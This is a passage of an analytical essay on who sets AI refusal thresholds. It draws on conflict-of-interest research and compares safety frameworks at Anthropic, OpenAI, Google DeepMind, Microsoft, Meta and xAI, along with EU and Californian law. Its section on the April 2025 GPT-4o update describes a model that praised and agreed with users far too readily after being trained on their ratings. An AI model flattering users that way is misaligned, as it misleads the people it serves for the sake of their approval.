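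Two advocates are cheaper. If each earns a bonus only when the decision goes their way, each search earns the bonus with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A bonus of about 4.2 is then enough, and the company expects to pay 2 in total. With a single investigator, once searches succeed at least half the time, the second search no longer improves the chance of earning the bonus, so no bonus of this kind will get both sides investigated.

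This result is weaker if a company can pay for evidence directly, as Anthropic did when it offered rewards to people who broke its filter. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that allows such payments, still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones. The model also assumes that nobody can hide or invent evidence. A real product team could hide an awkward test result, but a real advocate could too and would have even more reason to.

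Beniers and colleagues add that advocates may work better one after the other, because the second one's reward can then depend on what the first one found. They compare this to government budgets, in which spending ministries ask for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. In an AI company, product staff could present their evidence for a looser rule, and a safety team could then earn credit for finding good reasons to keep the old one. Working in turn takes longer or leaves less time for each search, which is a problem when a launch is three weeks away.

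### Sincere bias

These economic models treat people as calculating. Psychologists who study conflicts of interest think that most biased professionals believe what they are saying. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe a process they call "moral seduction", in which people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly, usually without noticing. The article is theoretical and draws on other people's experiments.

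It also describes how small concessions could grow. An auditor lets a client use a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. By the fourth year the auditor is helping to hide the problem. The paper offers this sequence as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

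Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of the theory on 139 professional auditors. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company under review had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest and only just statistically significant. But the auditors had reasons to be on their guard, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

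A second experiment used real money. The researchers put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and their two agents, to negotiate the sale of a fictional company that eight professors of accounting and finance had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers an estimate that the clients never saw, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the professors' figure. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents had nothing to gain from slanting these estimates, so they probably believed them.

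The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. A product manager who sincerely promises to allow for the pressure to launch may still correct for only a small part of it.

The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in the client's result, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. Pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. In a third experiment every agent received a fixed $9, and the gap remained ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Getting to know the client had no significant effect either.

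If this is right, the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend would not be enough, because working for one side can by itself bias a person's judgement. However, the second experiment had only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, too few to rule out a sizeable effect of money. A $3 prize is also a weak incentive to be careful. The experiments are much better evidence that taking a side biases judgement than that pay doesn't.

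Moore, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people approve other people's biased proposals more readily than they make biased proposals themselves. If so, a safety reviewer who only signs off on the product team's changes would be more likely to approve a biased change than to propose one. The auditor experiment tested this by having half the auditors work out their own answer before they saw the question about the company's accounts, but this made no detectable difference.

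### Admitting the conflict

A company might keep joint ownership and disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned more for accurate guesses.

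The average jar held $18.16. Advisers suggested an average of $16.48 when they, like the estimators, earned more if the estimators guessed accurately. When advisers earned more for high guesses and the estimators didn't know it, the average suggestion was $20.16. It rose to $24.16 when a note in large type disclosed the conflict to the estimators. The gap between the advisers' suggestions and their private estimates grew from $3.32 without the note to more than $7 with it.

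Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the listener, or may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect the listener to apply. Estimators generally did not discount the advice enough. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers tested both explanations in further studies and again concluded that disclosure can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

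In other experiments, disclosure has reduced bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three sets of them. In one, listeners learned the true answer afterwards and advisers could earn a reputation. In another, listeners could punish bad advice, and in the third, advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made deliberate lying unrealistically easy to spot, whereas a doctor with a drug company contract may honestly think that the company's drug is best. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is a good one. It also suggests that disclosure should work where somebody can soon check the advice against the truth, which nobody can do for a biology filter.

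Disclosure is also harder to act on in this setting. An investor who learns that a broker is biased can try to discount the broker's advice, but a person who might die in an epidemic cannot discount somebody else's refusal threshold. Disclosure could still help by embarrassing a company into changing its arrangements. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money, which found that disclosure can be beneficial when advisers can avoid the conflict. An AI company usually can, at least in how it divides responsibilities among its own staff.

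### The argument for drift

Together, the models and experiments support an argument that joint ownership will loosen refusal thresholds over time. It has four premises:

1. Wrong refusals are visible to the owner.
2. Serious misuse is rare, and its effects come late.
3. Setting the threshold leaves room for judgement.
4. The owner's pay and standing follow usefulness.

These premises explain why an owner might choose a loose threshold, but not why the threshold would keep moving. For it to keep moving, each revision has to start from the last one, as in the story of the auditor. If ten successive releases each raise the cut-off by a quarter, it rises from 0.001 to about 0.009. A reviewer who compares each version only with its predecessor will see ten small changes. A period without incidents may also persuade the owner that the last change was safe, even when the period is much too short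 to show that.

Complaints about refusals reach companies quickly, as Patro's did, but they reveal only the customer's part of the loss. If a blocked request delays a new drug, the patients who would have taken it don't complain to the company. The product owner therefore feels only part of both b and h, and if the shortfalls are equal, they cancel out, as the last row of the table shows. The argument holds only if the owner feels a larger share of b than of h. For biology this is probably true, because a frustrated biologist can cancel a subscription, while most victims of an epidemic would never have been customers. It is less clear when the model gives a vague answer instead of refusing, since users may not realise what they have missed.

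Attacks are so rare that a team may not learn from experience that its cut-off is too loose. Suppose, as before, that one harmful answer in a million leads to an attack, and that an attack does as much harm as a billion ordinary answers do good. A service with a million requests a day that switches from the strict cut-off to the loose one will give 15 more harmful answers a day, or about 5,500 a year. The switch is a bad one, because it adds about 15,000b of expected harm a day to save 4,500b of usefulness. But the service should expect only one extra attack in roughly 180 years, which is too long for anyone on the team to learn from. At a hundred million requests a day, the extra attack would come after about two years on average, and the team could learn from it only if investigators traced it to the model.

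This premise is weaker for hacking, where attacks are common and victims often notice them. Testers can also show a company that its filter is weak before anyone exploits it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A company that pays outsiders to attack its filters and takes the results seriously has partly solved the problem of delay.

Companies use tests that leave room for judgement, such as whether a model can "significantly help" an attacker. Cain and Banker argue that conflicts of interest do the most damage in such grey areas, because people can sincerely conclude that the option that suits them is also right. A minimum catch rate, measured on attacks that the product team did not choose, would remove much of this discretion. A fixed limit on wrong refusals, like the one Anthropic's researchers used for their 2025 filter, protects only usefulness.

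The premise about pay has the least evidence because AI companies say little publicly about how they reward the people who set thresholds. But the argument may not fully depend on it, since agents on fixed fees were biased too in the experiments. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also cite research showing that people who must justify themselves to a boss with known views tend to move towards those views. A salaried engineer whose manager badly wants a launch could be in that position even without a bonus.

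### Could one owner weigh both costs?

The best argument for joint ownership is that someone has to make the trade-off. An owner who hears from both biologists and security testers can directly compare the harm from refusing with the harm from answering, while a separate safety team may drift towards the cut-off of 0.0001. The formula partly supports this, since an owner with balanced incentives chooses the neutral cut-off.

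A company could try to create that balance by penalizing the product team for failures. If the team lost one point for each wrongly blocked user and 999 for each harmful request missed in testing, with both weighted by how common such requests are in real traffic, its score would follow the neutral rule. This is a sound answer to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because it measures the task that previously went unmeasured. But it works only if somebody outside the team writes the tests and sets the 999-point penalty. A team that controls either can improve its score by choosing easier attacks or arguing for a lower penalty. The company therefore still has to divide the work, although it can let the product team make the final adjustment to the cut-off.

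The agents in the company-sale experiment are a further reason for doubt because, like a joint owner, they had to take one side and then judge impartially. They failed to be impartial even when honesty paid slightly better. Advocacy suggests a different arrangement, in which one person still makes the trade-off but two others bring the evidence. An executive above both teams can make the trade-off, if the executive's own incentives don't favor one side.

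### Liability and reputation

The company may bear the missing harm anyway, because a disaster would bring lawsuits and ruin its reputation. This could work well for moderate harms. If a court makes a company pay in full for a hacking attack that its model assisted, m is close to 1.

The largest harms are different, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion helps cause an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. Even if the courts are sure to take everything, the company bears only 5% of the harm, and the cut-off that looks right to it rises from 0.001 to about 0.02. If the attack has only an even chance of being traced to its model, the cut-off rises to nearly 0.04. Fines do little to close the gap, since California's maximum of $1 million per violation is a ten-millionth of the damage in this example.

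Timing weakens the threat further. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues doubt that distant and uncertain penalties can outweigh immediate rewards, and they note that people tend to risk a larger loss later rather than accept a sure loss now. They also point out that an accounting firm wants to protect its name, but an individual auditor's career may depend on pleasing one client. Similarly, a product manager may have moved to another company long before anyone discovers what a looser filter allowed.

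Concern for reputation can also make a developer too strict. After the Amazon report, Anthropic had reason to give the requests it went on to block far more weight than their true harm warranted. Fear of scandal is a poor substitute for an estimate of h because it depends on what attracts attention.

Competition does not fix this either. Deck and Tracy concluded in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers with reputations to protect compete for clients. In their experiment, bad advice hurt the client, who could take business elsewhere. A loose refusal threshold mostly hurts people who are not clients, while the clients ask for fewer refusals. An AI company that competes harder for their business therefore has more reason to agree.

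## Who decides under the AI companies' safety frameworks

When a product team and a safety team disagree about a refusal threshold, the executive above them both decides, so that person's incentives can matter more than either team's. AI companies describe decisions at this level in their safety frameworks. If tests suggest that a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, specialists assess how much help it gives, and a person or committee recommends whether to release it and with what safeguards. Someone then approves or rejects the plan. A board oversees that person, and an auditor checks that everyone followed the rules.

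The table shows who fills these roles at Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, and xAI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust in the first row is a group of outside trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors. Companies revise their frameworks often, so each row gives the year of the version it describes.

| Company | Assesses and recommends | Approves | Oversees or audits |
|---|---|---|---|
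| Anthropic, 2026 | Staff experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust, yearly outside check of procedure |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safety staff assess, Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety committee of the board |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who write a safety case | An internal governance body | An internal safety council |
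| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who test the model | Executives in charge of AI governance | Board and internal audit |
| Meta, 2025 | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified |
| xAI, 2025 | A "risk owner" for each type of danger | Not specified | Not specified |

### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the safeguards around them. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and their criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release should go ahead. Ordinarily, the board and the Trust hear about the decision only afterwards.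 Both officials must approve, so either can presumably block a release, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them.

Safety staff have no vote in this process, but at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. An executive who tried to hide a bad test result would therefore run a real risk of exposure. These protections help much less when everyone can see the evidence and the two approvers sincerely give it less weight than the experts do.

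The assessment itself can depend on employees' opinions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how Anthropic had judged whether its models could automate AI research. Because the models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. People who use a model all day know a lot about it, and the survey wasn't about refusals. But all 16 worked for the company that sells the model, and in the company-sale experiment, working for one side was enough to bias people's honest estimates.

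Anthropic's chief executive is Dario Amodei. In 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. The current policy describes the role but doesn't name who holds it. However, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, lists the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances in capability, which suggests that one person still held both jobs then.

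The officer's duties would be heavy even for someone with no other job. They include approving releases, checking major contracts against the policy, ensuring that safety work has enough resources, and deciding what the policy means in doubtful cases. A research leader who does all this has to judge the products of his own field, and may also have to decide whether money goes to the safeguards or to the next model.

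Both men also own part of the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders has about 240 million shares. A separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so each founder's stake is roughly 1.4%, which would be worth about $7 billion at the $500 billion valuation in the earlier liability example. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each of them with about $1.4 billion. Anthropic is much stricter with the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither they nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family member or partner who works there.

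A chief executive with this much power can also use it to hold a product back. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Under the policy, no committee of safety staff could have ordered the pause, and the chief executive could presumably use the same authority to end it.

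The essay containing the announcement also shows why a sincere approver may struggle to separate safety from commercial success. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic can pull other companies towards responsible practices, and that this "works better if you are the leading company". He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If he is right about the influence, a successful launch has some safety value, which an approver can count in favour of release. But an approver could use this reasoning for almost every launch, and their shares gain value whether or not it is correct.

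### What Anthropic's board and Trust can stop

Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report in one situation, when what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead with a new model. This is a finding that AI is creating a high level of danger across the industry, but that the new model adds little because competitors' models are already as dangerous.

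Requiring a vote here is sensible because every company in a race can point to the others, so all of them could use the argument to justify releasing models that none would release alone. The word "major" is the weak point, because someone has to decide whether the comparison with competitors was central to the case or only supported it. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes these judgement calls, so one of the two people whose decision might go to a vote can influence whether it does.

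Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, but only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an earlier right to advance notice of certain important board actions. Notice gives the trustees time to object, but they can't stop an ordinary release themselves.

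The trustees' main power is indirect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock-market listing, confirms that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Directors of an American company can instruct or replace the chief executive, whatever the safety framework contains. Trustees who thought that Anthropic was releasing models recklessly could therefore appoint directors who would stop it. This power is a strong deterrent to a pattern of bad decisions, but it is a clumsy way to stop a particular release, and nobody would use it in a dispute over a biology filter's cut-off.

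A vacancy can also weaken it. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board as it stood in early October. Four of the seven seats were the Trust's to fill, but one of them was empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the company's president; and a representative of investors. The chief executive breaks ties, so if the Trust's three directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had voted to go ahead, Dario Amodei would have settled a dispute about his own decision. The Trust could prevent this by filling the seat.

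Under the October filing, the founders will also hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg explains that a majority of the founders, four of the seven, decides how to vote it. Even if all the public shareholders wanted a looser filter, they could not outvote the founders. This protects the company from some commercial pressure but also gives more power to the people who approve its releases.

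It is less clear whether anyone can overrule the Trust. loops found nothing in the company's pre-listing certificate that let other shareholders do so without the Trust's consent, but the trust agreement might allow it and isn't public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangement as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if employees join them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four members in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested, which its two approvers can't claim to be. But people with these backgrounds will usually depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a filter is strong enough, so the power to call in an outside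 reviewer may be more useful to them than the power to dismiss directors.

### Recommendation and rejection at OpenAI

OpenAI separates the recommendation from the approval more clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff write one report on a model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior safety staff, reviews both reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can reject the recommendation or decide without one, so the group can't block a release by refusing to finish its review.

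This gives OpenAI a committee with a formal opinion of its own, which Anthropic's process lacks. If the committee recommends a stricter filter and the chief executive refuses, people inside the company can tell that the recommendation was overridden and by whom. At Anthropic, the experts' draft and the executives' conclusion may end up in a single report, and a reader may not be able to tell where they differed.

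But OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, for one-year terms. A member who often recommends delay has reason to worry about being reappointed. More subtly, members can drift towards their bosses' known views. Leadership might never override a group like this because its members have learned what leadership will accept.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. But the board can only do so after management has decided, perhaps with a launch date already public. A rule could instead block any release the group objects to until the committee has voted. This would require no new bodies, and if the directors did nothing, the release would wait instead of going ahead.

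The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. At Anthropic, a similar argument goes to the board and the Trust. Publicity may be the better protection against a weak argument because competitors and researchers can check it, but a board vote works even when the details are too dangerous to publish. Neither company has promised both a public acknowledgment and a board vote.

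### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's process relies on a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. When a model reaches a capability threshold, general release has to wait until a corporate governance body accepts the case. The February 2025 version of the framework gave three internal councils as examples of such a body. A council involves more people than Anthropic's two approvers, but its independence depends on who sits on it. If most members run products, the same people are still responsible for both the model's usefulness and its safety.

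At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates make the final decision. Staff who recommend release must argue that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. The executives must also consider whether the testers made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This check is useful because half-hearted testing can easily keep a model below a threshold. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the process. On paper, Microsoft comes closest of the six to taking approval away from the product side, since the approvers' job is governance. But they still work for a company that sells the models, and they could delegate the decision to someone closer to the product.

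Meta's 2025 framework is closer to joint ownership. The relevant research or product teams review the residual risk, joined by a wider group of specialists when needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. The product team doesn't make the final decision, but it helps describe the risk to the leaders who do. If the product team is sincerely optimistic about the risk, the leaders may never see a disagreement that they need to settle.

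xAI's framework of August 2025 plans for a named risk owner for each of several dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and hacking. This makes it clear whom to ask when something goes wrong. But a single owner might also be responsible for making the model popular, and xAI does not specify who would approve a release over that person's objection. An owner without independence may have the blame for a bad threshold and little power to change it.

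### Everyday refusals

Most refusals do not involve these decision-makers. Anthropic states that its framework focuses on catastrophic risks and that other documents, such as its Usage Policy, cover other harms. When a model declines to discuss a drug dose or to write a fake phishing email for a company's training course, the published framework does not identify who chose that response.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage their users, and for AI that automates research, but none for hacking. The cybersecurity filter that annoyed so many of Fable's users, and led to a famous dispute, was therefore not a response to any of these thresholds. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate framework that it wrote for Californian law, as it explains in its introduction to that framework.

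For biology, Anthropic's policy sets a minimum by promising to keep filters "at least as robust" as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, which blocked more than 95% of automated attacks in testing. A product team that loosened the filter until it caught only 80% of the same attacks would break that promise. Above the minimum, the policy doesn't specify who may move the cut-off. Anthropic promises to follow the safeguards described in its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next one. It also says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

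This is a weak control on a filter because Risk Reports can be six months apart, and Anthropic adjusted Fable's filters repeatedly in a single summer. A team could make several small changes between reports, each seeming too minor to count as noteworthy. The Responsible Scaling Officer might first learn of them from a paragraph in a draft report, after millions of people had used the looser version. Companies may well have internal rules that prevent this, but their public commitments don't require any.

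Nobody in these procedures has the job of objecting to a filter that is too strict, either. Anthropic's Risk Report must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, so the approvers consider usefulness when they decide on a release. But when the filter wrongly turns away a biologist, only the product team represents them in the process.

Anthropic recommends a strong limit on individual power in one case, when AI can automate AI research. It thinks leading developers should then restrict the ability of employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get round the rules on using their own models. The aim is to stop insiders from misusing unrestricted systems, but the same controls could prevent a single executive from quietly switching off a public filter. Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and does not promise to follow it on its own.

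### How complete are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of the frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older dangerous industries. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The governance criteria include a named owner for each risk, someone with the standing to challenge management, and internal and external auditors.

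Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from their competitors. Such a company would still miss nearly half the marks, partly because no company had tried some of the practices that are normal in older industries.

The scores grade what companies publish about their safety frameworks, so a company would lose marks for not disclosing a careful safety committee and gain them for describing an excellent one that it ignores. The scores also depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria, and on the assumption that methods from fields such as aviation suit AI. They predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. The study is good evidence that outsiders can't find out who decides, but much weaker evidence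 of how well the companies decide.

Mowshowitz is more doubtful about what even a well-written framework can achieve. He points out that Anthropic's policy relies on the company making a "strong argument" for safety and that Anthropic can change the text at any time, so "the central principle is trust". This is a little harsh, because the company must publish its changes and the board must approve them. Still, an outsider cannot hold the two approvers to any fixed standard of proof.

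### European and Californian law

The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers goes further than any of the companies in dividing up responsibility. Measure 8.1 distinguishes between overseeing serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. It also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the risks.
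- Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, own them.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work. This person must not also run research or product development.
- An internal or external auditor provides assurance.

The second point makes the head of product responsible for the product's risks, which is surprising in a code meant to control danger. The reasoning is that people who create a risk should have to deal with it rather than leave safety to another department. The Code allows one person to be responsible for both the product and its risks on condition that someone else of similar rank, with no product to launch, acts as a monitor.

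By this standard, a chief science officer can be responsible for the models' risks but cannot also be the independent monitor of those risks. If Kaplan still holds both posts, Anthropic would need another executive as monitor to meet the standard. It could have one whom its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention, and the Code allows companies to meet the measure in other ways. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group leaves a similar gap, because it is a committee that leadership appoints rather than an executive with separate authority.

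Measure 8.2 requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, which covers what it calls a healthy risk culture, companies should let staff challenge decisions, protect those who raise concerns, and give risk assessors enough independence and suitable incentives to judge risks without bias. A satisfaction bonus for the person who sets the biology filter would be hard to reconcile with this measure.

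Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Developers that don't sign must still satisfy the AI Act another way. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and its timetable allowed the European Commission to impose fines from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, or two thousand times California's maximum for a single violation.

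Signatories to the Code also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, a term the Code defines as going beyond best practice (METR, 2025). If Stelling and colleagues are right that the best existing practices add up to only 52%, copying a competitor's decision process may not be enough.

California's SB 53 requires less. Since January 1, 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance, their use of outside assessors, and how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The law doesn't require the person who approves a release to be independent of the product, and it doesn't give safety officers a veto. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations.

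GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for both California's SB 53 and the European law. This helps explain why SB 53 mostly holds companies to procedures they wrote themselves. If a framework allows the chief executive to reject the safety committee's advice, a chief executive who rejects it is still following the framework. A company could reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate document to comply with the Californian law. A breach of the two-approver procedure may therefore not carry a fine unless that document contains the same promise.

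SB 53 may have more effect through employees. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, it protects whistleblowers who report violations or specific and substantial dangers to public safety, and it requires companies to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. An engineer who saw a product manager weaken a weapons filter to meet a launch date would have some legal protection in reporting it. But if the manager had the authority to make the change and sincerely believed it was safe, the engineer might have only a difference of opinion to report.

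## How limits at AI companies have moved since 2025

Publicly known changes to AI companies' limits since 2025 have been more mixed than expected if joint ownership loosens limits over time. In that case, most changes would be loosenings, and loosenings would be most common where product staff have the most control. The record consists mainly of larger changes that companies announced or that reporters and critics noticed. The public rarely hears about a disagreement between an engineer and a product manager over a filter.

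| Date | Company | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Right to lower safeguards if a rival has weaker ones | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | How readily ChatGPT flatters its users | Looser, then reversed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Which thieves its security must be able to stop | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Weapons safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Stricter |
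| May 2025 | Meta | Who reviews the risks of new features | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause if safeguards fall short | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Security and refusals for its Astra model | Stricter |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Stricter |
| October 2026 | Moonshot | Cyberattack material in training data | Stricter |

Only the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and Astra directly involve refusal thresholds. The other changes concern theft, flattery, training or the rules for making decisions. They are still relevant because executives made them while weighing safety against the next launch.

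### A model that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version praised users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against the favourable results. The company launched the update and began to withdraw it three days later.

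The failure involved the model's manners rather than its handling of dangerous requests. But it is the clearest public case in which a product measure outweighed reviewers' doubts, and it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that people neglect whatever their employer can't measure. OpenAI does not say who made the decision or whether that person was also responsible for ChatGPT's growth. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries later reported in The New York Times that users who tried the version were more likely to come back, and that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had warned about the version.

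OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It evidently rejected the more innocent explanation that overruling testers could be a reasonable policy that failed once. The argument for that explanation is that testers may often have vague doubts about versions that turn out to be fine, and a company that delayed every launch over such doubts would release very little.

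It could correct the mistake in days because hundreds of millions of people could see the error. A biology filter that was too loose would also have pleased its users, but none of them would have complained.

### Permission to follow a rival

Ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI revised its safety framework and gave itself the right to lower its requirements if a rival's safeguards were weaker. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to acknowledge any such change publicly, check its effect on overall risk, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The leaders responsible for the company's commercial success would also decide whether to lower the requirements.

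OpenAI justifies the clause by saying that the risks may change when competitors release new models. This is partly right, because refusing prevents little harm when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But a company losing customers to a less careful rival has a commercial reason to reach the same conclusion. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI.

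The condition about staying more protective would stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. A third company with no such rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable, which is hard to do from outside.

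The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI must test for under the framework. Fortune described this as turning a mandatory test for disinformation into a voluntary one. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It wanted the framework to focus on dangers that are severe, measurable and either sudden or irreversible. That principle is coherent, but the change also left the company with one fewer test to pass before a launch. The Decoder noted that the revision came soon after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews.

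Although the clause lets OpenAI loosen its limits, the company does not appear to have announced any adjustment under it, and its largest known changes in 2026 tightened limits.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons than its earlier models had. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Anthropic (2026), announcing a later version of its policy, explains that its models by then passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appeared before such studies could finish.

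The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say, as they do now, and they resolved the doubt by choosing the stricter filter. This is evidence that people who answer for a product don't always interpret unclear tests in its favour. Anthropic says its policy gave researchers a reason to build more accurate filters by requiring better safeguards for more capable models. If that is right, the policy improved the filter itself as well as moving its cut-off.

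The decision also cost less than it would have a year earlier. By early 2025 Anthropic's researchers had a filter that wrongly refused few people, and the company says it could put the whole set of safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". A reputation for caution also helps Anthropic sell to cautious businesses. The episode therefore shows that these two executives would accept a moderate commercial cost under uncertainty, but not what they would do if the cost were large.

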